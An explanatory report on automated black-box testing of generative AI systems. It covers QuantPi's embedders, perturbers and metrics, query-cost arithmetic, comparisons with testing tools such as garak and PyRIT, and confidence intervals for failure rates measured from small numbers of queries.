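# Automated black-box risk assessment of generative AI: embedders, perturbers, metrics and small query budgets

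## What black-box risk assessment is and where the three-part design came from

In black-box risk assessment, a tester sends inputs to an AI system, reads the outputs, and estimates how often the system fails and how much harm those failures could do. The tester does not see the system's code, training data or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In the automated form, software generates the inputs, grades the outputs and compiles the results.

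One design for such software builds its tests from three kinds of function. Embedders extract properties from data, such as the language or topic of a question. Perturbers change an input in a defined way, such as by adding typing errors. Metrics turn the system's behaviour into numbers. The vocabulary comes from QuantPi, a German company. Much of the design's appeal is economy, since every question to a commercial AI system takes time and costs money, and a buyer would like to learn a lot from a few. What a buyer can conclude from a few questions depends partly on how such systems produce their answers.

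### Why the same question gets different answers

Generative systems produce new text, images, sound or video. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) contrasts them with systems that analyse existing data. A chatbot usually runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how texts tend to continue.

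*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a language model responds to a prompt. The model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes the text so far, including any hidden instructions from the company that runs the service, and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula converts the scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder then picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different 20-token continuations.

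Users or providers can reduce randomness in a model's answers by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the decoder always picks the token with the highest score, but commercial services can still give different answers to the same question, as the AI company Thinking Machines points out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits, and that order depends partly on how many requests the hardware processes together in a batch. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can decide which one is picked, so a customer's answer may depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports similar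 effects from the number and version of the graphics processors. These effects are most pronounced in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working, because a small early difference can change the rest of the chain.

Whole products vary more than bare models do. Hydari and Iqbal use the example of a customer-support agent, a chatbot that can also look up accounts and issue refunds. Given the same message, it may ask a clarifying question on one run, check the account on the next and recommend a human colleague on another. The documents or databases it consults may also have changed between runs.

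A single answer is only one of several the system might give, so a tester who wants to know the range has to ask the same question more than once. The cost of testing is measured in queries, where a query is one call to the system under test, with one input and one output. Asking a question five times uses five queries. If a second model grades the answers, its calls also cost money, but they should be counted separately because they yield no new behaviour from the system under test.

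### Who can see inside

The terms for degrees of access come from security and software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access is unrestricted, so an auditor can inspect the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes) and the gradients (which show how small changes would shift the result), and can train the model further. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include token probabilities. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data, source code and the developer's own test results but doesn't by itself let an auditor look inside the model.

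Buyers mostly have black-box access because the makers of the leading commercial models do not share the weights. QuantPi has marketed its platform to buyers with this limited access. Müller's *EU investment boosts QuantPi's mission for trustworthy AI technology* (2024) describes companies using the platform to assess generative AI tools before buying them. Often the seller has no access to the model's internals either. Unique, which supplies AI assistants to banks, builds on pre-trained models from providers such as Microsoft and Google, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Unique x QuantPi* (2025), which describes a small trial of one of those assistants.

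Outside auditors have little more access. Most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Even auditors who negotiate further access can often only query the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report developers' concerns that deeper access could leak trade secrets or help an attacker, and that supervising it takes staff time. Evaluators may also have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. For evaluators limited to the public product, rate limits may also prevent them from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result.

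Deployers, the firms that use a model in their own business, can often see more than its inputs and outputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial advisory firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can read its own logs, its hidden instructions to the model and the documents the assistant consulted, but it has no access to the weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this grey-box access, using the term more loosely than Casper and colleagues do, and consider it the most common kind in practice. So a deployer that tests only inputs and outputs has often chosen to leave other evidence unused, perhaps because the same test then works on every product.

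That portability is an advantage. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit should have at least black-box access, the weakest form of access to a trained model. It works whatever the internals look like, and it provides evidence about the specific system under audit, where a description might be out of date or incomplete. However, an auditor can vouch only for the answers actually collected. Casper and colleagues note that the possible inputs are far too numerous to cover and that the results depend on how evaluators choose among them. The 2024 work's claim that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice is therefore too strong.

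### Failures, failure rates and risks

Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that an overdraft is free when it costs 15 euros. This is a failure, meaning that one output falls short of one standard on one occasion. Because the chatbot chooses its tokens partly by chance, the same question might get the right answer a minute later.

A failure rate is the share of outputs that fail over a defined set of inputs. If the chatbot gets 2 of 100 questions wrong, its failure rate on those questions is 2 per cent. Harder questions, or the same questions with typing errors, would probably give a different rate, so a rate means very little unless the inputs are reported with it.

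Risk depends on the consequences of errors as well as how often they occur. Suppose two chatbots each answer 10,000 questions a month and get 2 per cent, or 200, wrong. The first gives out branch opening hours, and its errors cause wasted trips. The second tells borrowers whether they may suspend their loan payments, and some of its errors could lead to default. If an employee checks every answer from the second chatbot before it goes out, the risk falls, even though the model's failure rate stays the same.

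Weidinger and colleagues make the same point using misinformation as an example. A test can show that a system tends to produce false statements, but whether anyone is deceived depends on who uses the system, the setting, and whether the application clearly marks synthetic content. They regard tests of the system's own behaviour as critical but insufficient, because context determines whether a capability leads to harm.

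Queries can provide an estimate of how often a system fails on the test inputs, but the number of customers, the money at stake and whether a human checks the output have to come from other sources. Marketing tends to blur this distinction. The OECD's *QuantPi Platform for AI Risk Management*, an entry in its catalogue of AI tools, says QuantPi's software automatically calculates "the likelihood of AI risks". CORDIS's *AI risk tests expose hidden flaws in generative AI*, an EU article about QuantPi's project, is more careful in one respect, because it leaves people to define the intended use, set the acceptance thresholds and decide whether to deploy.

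### Grading an answer automatically

Software has to recognise failures before it can count them. The simplest aid is a reference answer, also called "ground truth", which the testers accept as correct. Writing one usually takes an expert's time, and a chatbot can give a correct answer in words the expert didn't anticipate.

Embedding vectors help with the wording. An embedding vector is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, computed in such a way that similar items lie close together. Software can then measure how near the chatbot's answer comes to the reference answer even where the two share few words. (An embedder in QuantPi's sense is a broader thing. It may return a vector, but it may equally return a category such as "question about mortgages", or a plain number such as the length of the question.)

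Another option is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs against a reference answer or written criteria. It saves many hours of human reading, but it makes mistakes and can grade the same answer differently on different runs.

Many business chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system searches a store of documents, adds the passages it finds to the prompt, and has the model write an answer from them. If the system discloses those passages, testers can compare the answer with them as well as with a reference answer.

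### How QuantPi came to the three parts

QuantPi came out of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research centre for cybersecurity, in 2020. *CISPA start-up QuantPi explains how machines think* (Theobald, 2022) describes the company two years later, when it had twelve employees and no product for generative AI. Its three founders, Philipp Adamidis, Antoine Gautier and Artur Suleymanov, had started from a mathematical theory for modelling complex networks that Gautier developed in his dissertation. Their software at the time, AutoXAI, was meant to show clients which data and criteria had gone into an AI model's decision. So the company first focused on explaining decisions rather than on measuring behaviour, which is what embedders, perturbers and metrics are for.

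QuantPi turned to generative AI with public funding. In February 2024 CISPA announced that the company had won a grant of 2.5 million euros from the European Innovation Council, an EU funding body. Müller reports that only 7 per cent of 648 applications succeeded. The EU's project record, CORDIS's *First risk management platform for generative AI testing*, gives the objective as a platform that automatically assesses performance, fairness, robustness and explainability. The three parts, which the objective does not mention, appear in the company's account of the first year, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* (February 2024 to January 2025). It lists the concept of "embedders, metrics, and perturbers" among the things QuantPi had developed. The concept was meant to let users fit a test suite to a particular system by specifying the appropriate parts. PiCrystal, the company's testing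 engine, generates the suites. QuantPi claims in the same account that PiCrystal detects unintended behaviour with "a minimal number of queries" and works faster than separate tests would, but does not give the number.

The ideas are older than the project. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues described tests of how much a model's performance deteriorates when people prompt it in different languages or about different groups, which amounts to sorting test inputs by a property and comparing the scores. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues treated scoring models on test sets and searching for inputs that provoke harmful outputs as ordinary black-box practice. QuantPi seems to have added a common vocabulary and software that combines the parts automatically.

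The engine is proprietary, so outsiders can say little about how well the packaging works. The OECD's catalogue lists no use cases for it and includes a disclaimer that the organisation has not vetted the tools it displays. Requirements for such tools are still at an early stage. *DIN SPEC 92006* (Kaharova, Komenda and colleagues, 2026), from Germany's standards institute, sets out some of them, and its 25 authors include an Antoine Gautier, which is also the name of QuantPi's co-founder. Independent evidence therefore has to come mostly from research on similar functions.

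### Few queries, wide coverage, reliable scores

A buyer wants a black-box assessment to need few queries, have wide coverage, and produce reliable scores. Coverage is the share of relevant input types, or combinations of types, that the tests reach. Scores are reliable if repeating the test would give similar figures and those figures reflect real failures. Each of these goals is fairly easy to achieve by giving up on the others.

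The bank, for example, might have a budget of 240 queries. Its customers ask about six topics in four languages and five recognisable styles, from full sentences to hurried messages with typing errors. That makes 120 combinations, so an even spread gives each one two queries. This covers every combination, but the measured failure rate for each can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. A hundred queries per combination would give far better estimates but require 12,000 queries, plus as many calls to an LLM judge if one grades every answer. Asking each question five times to see how much the answers vary would bring the total to 60,000 queries.

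The bank could instead spend all 240 queries on one combination and learn nothing about the other 119. Or it could spread them evenly and report a single average failure rate. That average would be steadier than the estimate for any one combination, but a combination in which the chatbot always fails would raise it by less than one percentage point.

A middle course is to group the same 240 answers by one property at a time. This gives more useful numbers, with 40 answers for each topic, 60 for each language and 48 for each style. But if the chatbot fails only on mortgage questions in Portuguese with typing errors, the fault will appear in at most two answers, and the bank may well attribute them to chance.

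## How a test suite is assembled from the three parts

The bank could group its 240 answers by topic, language and style because every question had a label for each. In PiCrystal, QuantPi's testing engine, embedders attach such labels.

Most public information about PiCrystal comes from QuantPi or its partners and funders. These documents are fairly good evidence of the tool's design, because customers would soon notice a missing component, but weak evidence of its performance. For example, an embedder that sorts questions by topic may often pick the wrong topic, and neither CORDIS's account of the project's first year nor the AI Verify Foundation's account of the trial with Unique gives an error rate for any of the parts.

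### The parts as functions

The system under test is a function *f* that maps an input *x* to an output *f*(*x*). The output is partly random, so *f*(*x*) is one sample from the possible outputs. The dataset *D* is a list of *n* inputs, usually with a reference answer for each.

An embedder *e* takes an item of data and returns a category, a number or a vector. PiCrystal uses embedders mainly to sort data, and the AI Verify Foundation describes them as categorisers or annotators of data that "represent test scenarios". All the questions with the same category form a slice. Numbers such as question length first need cut-offs (for example, under ten words or over thirty), and vectors need software that groups similar vectors together. Someone has to choose the cut-offs, and moving them changes the slices and their failure rates.

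A perturber *p* takes an input *x* and returns an altered input, *p*(*x*). Counting "no change" as a perturber lets the original questions fit the same scheme. Testers can also chain perturbers, such as translating a question and then adding typing errors, and each chain counts as another perturber. The original reference answer remains usable only if the alteration doesn't change the correct answer.

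A metric *m*, in the AI Verify Foundation's definition, takes the model, a dataset and possibly some settings, and returns values for performance, robustness or fairness. In symbols this is *m*(*f*, *D*, *θ*), where *θ* stands for the settings. One metric in the Unique trial measured cosine similarity. Software turns the system's answer and the reference answer into vectors **a** and **b** and computes

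**a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The metric was the share of answers whose similarity passed a threshold, and the testers used two thresholds, 0.4 and 0.8. So embedding vectors did appear in the trial, but inside a metric. The properties that the testers varied among the queries, as Unique's *AI Verify Foundation* also lists them, were much plainer: type, domain, length and complexity.

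The trial's other metric for the assistant was faithfulness, which measures how closely an answer keeps to the passages the system retrieved. A language model splits the answer and the passages into separate claims and counts how many of the answer's claims appear in the passages. If eight out of ten do, the score is 0.8.

A scenario combines one embedder, one perturber and one metric. Its score for a slice in which the embedder returns the value *v* is

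*m*(*f*, {*p*(*x*) : *x* in *D*, *e*(*x*) = *v*}, *θ*).

The software picks the questions that have the property, alters each one, and scores the system on the altered set. It should check for the property in the original question, because a badly misspelt copy might end up in the wrong slice. Robustness is the difference between the scores with and without the alteration. Fairness can be the difference in scores between slices, such as customers who write in German and those who write in Turkish.

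Under QuantPi's definition, a metric receives the model itself, so it can send its own queries and increase the total number a test uses. For example, a metric could send a follow-up query whenever an answer looks doubtful. Cosine similarity and faithfulness are output-only metrics, which need nothing more from the system than the answers (and passages) it has already returned.

### One run from start to finish

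Suppose the bank has 100 questions, and one of them is "What does it cost to go overdrawn?" The embedders label it as a seven-word English question about accounts, without calling the chatbot. One perturber then misspells "overdrawn" and another turns the question into a hurried phone message, making three versions including the original. The software sends all three to the chatbot and stores each answer with the question, its labels and the name of the perturber.

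The software then grades every stored answer with every metric and averages each metric's grades over each slice. The answer about overdrafts therefore counts towards each metric's scores for accounts, English and short questions.

The AI Verify Foundation does not describe PiCrystal's sequence in this detail. It reports that data scientists run the scenarios through a Python library and that "removal of redundant workloads" lowers the computing cost. PiCrystal probably stores each answer once and scores it many times, or does something similar, since that is the obvious way to remove redundant work.

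The documentation of garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for security weaknesses, is more explicit. The tool first records the system's responses and later scores them with detectors, each of which looks for one kind of failure (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024, *garak*). garak's *attempt* describes the record that makes this possible, which holds a single prompt, all the responses to it and, under each detector's name, a list with one score per response. According to garak's *Reporting*, a status number shows whether the prompt is unsent, has responses awaiting scoring, or has been answered and scored. A separate program can recalculate the confidence intervals (ranges that allow for chance in the sample) from the saved file without querying the system again.

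The last step is reporting, and different readers need different reports. A data scientist may need results by metric and subgroup, a lawyer needs links to regulations, and a board wants a few indicators. Lukas Bieringer, QuantPi's head of policy and grants, told CORDIS that "all views must derive from the same statistical evidence base", so that anyone can trace a statement made to the board back to a specific test result. If the software has kept the chatbot's answers, a director could read those too.

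### What carries over to another system

The same scenarios will run on any other black box with the same signature (the format of its inputs and outputs), as the AI Verify Foundation points out, and on any other dataset with the same format. An embedder takes the question as input, a perturber rewrites it, and an output-only metric evaluates the answer. None of these functions depends on how *f* works inside, so a tester can replace the system without changing anything else.

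This helps a buyer compare three chatbots, and it may be even more useful after the purchase. CORDIS lists changes that can invalidate earlier tests, including a model update, a revised prompt and a new index for document retrieval. A bank that has kept its scenarios can rerun them after each change.

The Unique trial also shows the limits of reuse. QuantPi tested the investment assistant and the document search separately. Both take a written query, so the testers could vary length and question type and add typing errors in both cases. But the search returns a ranked list, set in this test to ten passages, so it needed its own metrics. One was mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second and 1/3 if it is third, and then averages the scores. This metric does not apply to a single written answer. Faithfulness cannot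 be measured for a chatbot that does not reveal the passages it retrieves.

A test can also match an application's signature and still be unsuitable for it. Two banks' chatbots both take text and return text, but if only one bank charges 15 euros for an overdraft, a reference answer stating that fee is wrong for the other. The AI Verify Foundation describes both embedders and perturbers as specific to a use case, and an embedder that sorts retail banking questions by topic would help little with queries about share prices. Generic parts, such as those based on typing errors or question length, are the easiest to reuse. A buyer that wants tests of its own products and policies will have to build much of that suite itself.

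### Where the saving in queries comes from

A test suite with four embedders, two perturbers and three metrics has 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 scenarios. If a tester has 100 inputs and runs each scenario separately, they send 100 original questions and 100 altered ones per scenario. That makes 200 calls per scenario and 4,800 calls for all 24.

If the scenarios share stored outputs, the system has to answer each original question once and each altered version once. That takes 100 × (1 + 2) = 300 calls, a sixteenth of the number. For *n* inputs, *P* perturbers and *k* answers to each version, the general formula is

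calls = *n* × (1 + *P*) × *k*.

The formula for the number of calls to the system doesn't include the number of embedders or metrics, because those parts act on the questions or on stored answers. Adding a fifth embedder or a fourth output-only metric therefore requires no extra calls, while adding a third perturber requires 100. The Unique trial fits the formula, with roughly 100 samples from the deployer and one modified copy of each, or about 200 calls for a single pass.

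Collecting *k* answers to each version multiplies the number of calls by *k*, so five answers each would bring the 300 calls to 1,500. Some metrics need these repeated answers, however. garak's hit@k, for example, is the share of prompts for which at least one of *k* responses fails. If every prompt fails once in five tries, the overall failure rate is 20 per cent but hit@5 is 100 per cent. Rescoring a file with one answer per prompt cannot produce hit@5.

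The wasteful plan's 4,800 calls put each original question to the system 24 times and each altered version 12 times, so differences among the repeated answers would show how steady the system is. The shared run can't measure this because it collects only one answer per version. Collecting five answers per version would make it possible and still take less than a third of the 4,800 calls.

The suite also makes calls to other models. Each metric that uses an LLM judge once per answer adds 300 calls. Faithfulness may need several calls per answer, since the judge has to extract claims before it can compare them. An embedder that uses a language model to name the topic of each question adds 100. Slicing adds no calls, as long as the software stores the grades along with the answers.

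None of this reduces the number of questions. Using a smaller set to represent a larger one is a different way to save, but it risks leaving out the questions on which the system fails.

### The claim of "more than five times faster"

In CORDIS's account of the project's first year, QuantPi claims that PiCrystal avoids redundant calculations and delivers results more than five times faster than "assessing each risk individually". CORDIS does not say which system QuantPi tested, which risks it assessed, how it ran the individual assessments or whether anyone timed them.

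In other public descriptions, Müller writes of "unprecedented speed" and the OECD entry of the "highest computational efficiency", both without a figure. CORDIS's project description, its article about the platform (*Innovating responsibly in an AI-driven era*) and its later article on hidden flaws contain no measurement of speed. QuantPi may have published a comparison elsewhere, but none of these documents refers to one.

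The number means little without the baseline, because it depends on what the suite is compared with. The shared run in the example above needs 300 calls. Running the 24 scenarios separately takes 16 times as many. A fresh run for each of the three metrics, with answers shared within each run, takes 3 times as many, and a fresh run for each perturber, with its own set of originals, takes 1.33 times as many. A tester who already stores the answers also needs 300 calls, so the shared run saves nothing. This last comparison is realistic, because garak stored its answers in 2024.

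The factor of five could come from the number of risk areas alone. CORDIS lists five areas (data quality, performance, fairness, robustness and explainability) "and more". Sending the same queries separately for each of six areas takes six times as many calls as sending them once. This explanation of QuantPi's figure is a guess.

The claim also concerns time, and calls account for only part of the time an assessment takes. Cutting the calls to a sixteenth by sharing answers makes the whole assessment five times faster only if waiting for the system took up about 85 per cent of the original time and everything else takes as long as before. That may happen when everything else is automated, but people did a great deal of work in the Unique trial. The AI Verify Foundation records 60 hours of work at QuantPi and 16 at Unique, against direct model costs of $3.60. Sixteen times as many calls would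 have cost about $58 at the same rate. Saving queries matters more for large suites, slow systems, strict rate limits or weekly tests than it did in that trial.

The idea of saving work by sharing pieces is plausible, and it seems to predate QuantPi's work on generative AI. Creative Destruction Lab's *QuantPi*, an undated profile of the company, describes an earlier PiCrystal that split methods for explaining AI decisions into "building blocks" and reassembled them for particular tasks. Some saving over separate tests follows from arithmetic, but the size of the saving in practice rests on QuantPi's own claim.

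### One sample behind every score

Sharing answers saves computation but adds no information. If each of the four embedders in the example sorts the questions into five groups, there are 20 slices. With three versions of each question and three metrics, the software can print 180 scores. All of them are computed from the same 300 answers to 100 questions, so they are not 180 independent findings.

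If none of the 100 questions is a Portuguese question about mortgages, the bank therefore can't detect the chatbot's failures on such questions, whichever embedder or metric it uses. Overlap between categories can also mislead the bank. If eight of the ten Portuguese questions are about mortgages, the same eight answers may cause poor scores for both Portuguese and mortgages, and the bank may look for two faults when there is only one. Among 180 scores, a few will also probably look alarming by chance.

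Reports can make the evidence look larger than it is. The totals in one of garak's summary tables count evaluations, which garak defines as attempts multiplied by detectors. By that method, 300 answers scored with three metrics count as 900 evaluations. Altered copies also inflate the count. Unique describes a trial with about 200 realistic tests, but about half were modified versions of existing samples, so the trial covered closer to 100 questions asked in two ways.

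Using the same questions throughout lets a bank fairly compare scores for questions with and without typing errors, whereas two separate sets might differ in difficulty. Similarly, if two metrics rate the same answers differently, the cause must lie in the metrics.

### Corresponding parts in other tools

Other tools divide the work in similar ways. Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, which examines a computer network by sending messages and analysing the replies. In garak's current design, described in *Key Concepts and Classes*, a generator connects to the system under test, a probe supplies prompts aimed at one weakness, a buff adjusts prompts before they are sent, and a harness coordinates the run. By default, each probe specifies the main and additional detectors that garak applies to the resulting output.

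PyRIT is Microsoft's toolkit for red teaming, the practice of trying to make a system fail. It reached version 1.0 in July 2026, according to *PyRIT*, an overview by the consultancy Rubinlake. Microsoft compares the components to Lego bricks because users can swap any of them. Users can also choose a converter that leaves the prompt unchanged, which is equivalent to the "no change" perturber.

Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Test model safety with automated risk assessment* documents a more recent arrangement, built on garak, that uses separate language models to write the prompts and to judge the answers. Red Hat offers the feature as a preview and does not recommend it for production use.

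| Function | PiCrystal | garak | PyRIT | Red Hat's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connects to the system | Any system with the right signature | Generator | Target | Address of a model, with or without its safety filters |
| Supplies inputs | User's dataset | Probes | Datasets | Language model that writes prompts |
| Labels inputs | Embedders | Tags on probes and attempts | Harm categories in ready-made scenarios | Harm category, region, writing style and others |
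| Alters inputs | Perturbers | Buffs | Converters | Successive strategies, including translation |
| Scores outputs | Metrics | Detectors, then evaluators | Scorers | Judge model |
| Keeps results | No public detail | Report file with one record per attempt | Memory, in a database | File storage and a report |
| Coordinates the run | Scenario generator | Harness | Attacks | Pipeline |

The tools differ most in how an input gets its label. PiCrystal's embedders extract properties from existing questions. If the questions come from real customers, their mix resembles actual use, but some slices may be nearly empty. In garak, the label mostly comes with the probe, because its author wrote it to target a particular weakness. Red Hat's assessment first picks a harm category, a region and a writing style, then has a language model write a prompt to match. This can fill every slice, but the designers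 choose the mix of prompts, so a bank could not treat the overall failure rate as the rate its customers will encounter.

Changing the labels after a run requires no new queries. garak, for example, can regroup the results of one run under several published classifications of weaknesses. Derczynski and colleagues found that different groupings gave different top-level results and different concentrations of failure, so the same answers can support a reassuring summary or a worrying one. They advise choosing a classification that suits the intended use.

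Altering the inputs takes many queries, whatever the step is called. In Microsoft's example, a converter that rephrases each prompt in 100 ways would need 10,000 calls for 100 prompts, and users can stack converters. PyRIT's converters and scorers can also call language models themselves, and a count of queries to the system being tested would not include those calls.

The formula does not work for tests that choose their next query based on earlier answers. Red Hat's assessment first sends every prompt unaltered, then tries each later strategy only on the prompts that the system has refused so far. By default there are eight harm categories with 30 rows each, or 240 prompts if every row yields one. The software collects two responses per prompt, so the first round takes 480 calls. Suppose one system refuses 200 of the prompts and another refuses 50. If the next strategy tries five variants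 of each, it needs up to 2,000 calls for the first system and 500 for the second. Testing the more cautious system therefore takes more calls, and the total can't be fixed in advance. From the second round on, the two systems also receive different prompts, so their success rates for a given strategy are not directly comparable. Red Hat's main figure avoids this problem by measuring the share of all the original prompts that produced harmful content under any strategy.

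## What statistical theory says about small numbers of queries

Suppose the bank picks 100 of its customers' questions at random, sends them to the chatbot and finds that 10 of the answers are wrong. The measured failure rate is 10 per cent, but another 100 questions might have produced 7 failures or 14, so the rate for all its customers' questions may not be exactly 10 per cent. How far off the figure could be depends mainly on the number of questions, but also on how the bank chose them and how many other figures it computed at the same time.

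### The range around a failure rate

Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a confidence interval. A sound method for computing 95 per cent intervals will, over many repeated tests, give a range that contains the true rate 95 per cent of the time. For *x* failures in *n* queries, with *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the ends of the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

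Ten failures in 100 queries give an interval from 5.5 to 17.4 per cent. Two failures in a slice of 20 are also 10 per cent, but the interval runs from about 3 to 30 per cent. A bank that would accept a rate of 5 per cent and reject one of 20 per cent can't decide from that slice. With the 40 answers the bank has for each topic, four failures would still give an interval from 4 to 23 per cent. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many queries.

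Many evaluators use a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It rests on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended this approach when most published scores for language models had no error bars. The formula works well for thousands of questions. For two failures in 20, however, it gives a range from −3 to 23 per cent, and for no failures it gives a range of zero width, which wrongly implies that the chatbot is certain never to fail.

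Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the simple formula's 95 per cent intervals did so only 92.5 per cent of the time. The Wilson intervals came close to their target even in the smallest tests. So did Bayesian intervals, which are calculated by first assuming that every rate is equally plausible and then updating on the results. The simulation favoured the Bayesian method somewhat, because it drew the true rates from the same assumption. When Bowyer and colleagues varied the assumption, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the simple ones.

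They decline to say exactly how many questions make the simple formula safe. A tester hardly needs that number, since standard software computes the Wilson interval just as easily.

Official guidance is also moving towards error bars. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, invited comments on draft practices until 31 March 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in a score) and advises organisations against generalising a result beyond its intended scope.

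### When nothing fails

A test without a single failure still leaves room for a fairly high failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5 per cent, which is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Queries, all answered correctly | Upper bound on the failure rate (95%) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
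| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 240 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

3/*n* is a good approximation for all but the smallest tests. The first row applies if the bank spreads 240 queries evenly over 120 combinations of topic, language and style. The bank would learn almost nothing from two correct answers about mortgages in Portuguese. A test of 100 queries with no errors is much stronger evidence, but a chatbot that passed it and answers 10,000 questions a month could still get nearly 300 of them wrong.

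Showing that a serious error occurs less than once in 1,000 answers therefore takes about 3,000 queries with no serious errors. A system with a true rate of one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing this test. To pass such systems reliably, a bank has to allow a few errors and send more queries.

Like any failure rate, the bound applies only to the kind of question in the test.

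### Altered copies and repeated questions

So far each query has been a separate question, but many test suites, like the one in the Unique trial, also include altered copies of questions. If a chatbot gets a question about the overdraft fee wrong, it will probably also get a copy with typing errors wrong, so the second answer adds less information than the answer to a new question would.

The correlation *r* measures how closely the results for copies of the same question agree. It is 0 if one result gives no help in predicting the other, and 1 if they always match. With *m* versions of each question, the variance of the overall failure rate (the square of its standard error) grows by a factor called the design effect:

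1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

For 100 questions in two versions each, with *r* = 0.6, the design effect is 1.6, so the 200 outputs carry as much information about the overall rate as 200/1.6 = 125 independent ones. If 20 of the 200 fail, a tester who ignores the correlation will report an interval of 6.6 to 14.9 per cent, but 5.9 to 16.5 per cent would be more accurate. Adding more versions of each question soon stops helping, because at the same correlation 100 questions can never provide more information than 100/0.6, or about 167, independent outputs.

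The value 0.6 is only an illustration, and real correlations vary a lot. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested the formula, which he credits to the survey statistician Kish, on a small mathematics model's answers to school mathematics problems generated from templates. For variants of the same template, *r* was about 0.74. Scores from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. Intervals that ignored the templates were about as wide in the second case as in the first, so the share containing the true score fell from 99 to 51 per cent.

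Qiu also found that the simple formula underestimated the increase by 13 to 21 per cent. His spread-out tests drew a large share of a limited pool of templates, which made their scores unusually steady. Once he allowed for this, the prediction was almost exact. Widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect brought their coverage back to between 93 and 98 per cent. This correction failed for a score that counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. The hit@k score in garak is built the same way, so the correction may fail there too.

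Translations seem to overlap less. Miller analysed a test in which the same 250 problems appear in ten languages, making 2,500 questions. Allowing for the shared problems raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. This increase implies a correlation of about 0.28, so the 2,500 questions give about as much information as 700 independent ones. The models and problems differ from Qiu's, so the two correlations aren't strictly comparable.

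The bank can estimate *r* from its own results only if it has enough different questions. Qiu tried a standard method that estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related tasks. When all 40 tasks in a coding test came from a single software project, the method's intervals never contained the true score, because one project can't be used to estimate how projects differ. Earlier results from other systems on the same tasks supplied this missing information quite well.

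Asking the identical question again is copying too. Miller splits the variance of a score over *n* questions with *k* answers each into two parts:

(*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*,

where *B* is the variance between questions, because some are harder than others, and *W* is the variance between answers to the same question. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which makes *B* = 1/12 and *W* = 1/6. The bank could use its 240 queries to ask 240 questions once each, for a standard error of 3.2 points, or 48 questions five times each, for 4.9 points. New questions are the better buy. If the bank has only 48 questions, though, asking them five times instead of once still cuts the standard error from 7.2 to 4.9 points. It shouldn't try to get the same benefit by lowering the temperature. Miller advises against that because it changes the behaviour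 under test and may increase the differences between questions.

This calculation concerns all the questions that customers might ask. The bank may care more about a fixed list, such as 48 legally required explanations. Differences in difficulty between questions then add no uncertainty, because the list contains every question that matters. The bank should therefore spend its query budget on repeating those questions, and five answers to each give a standard error of 2.6 points.

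*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST's guidance on the subject, calls these two aims benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A report that gives an interval without naming the measure is therefore hard to use.

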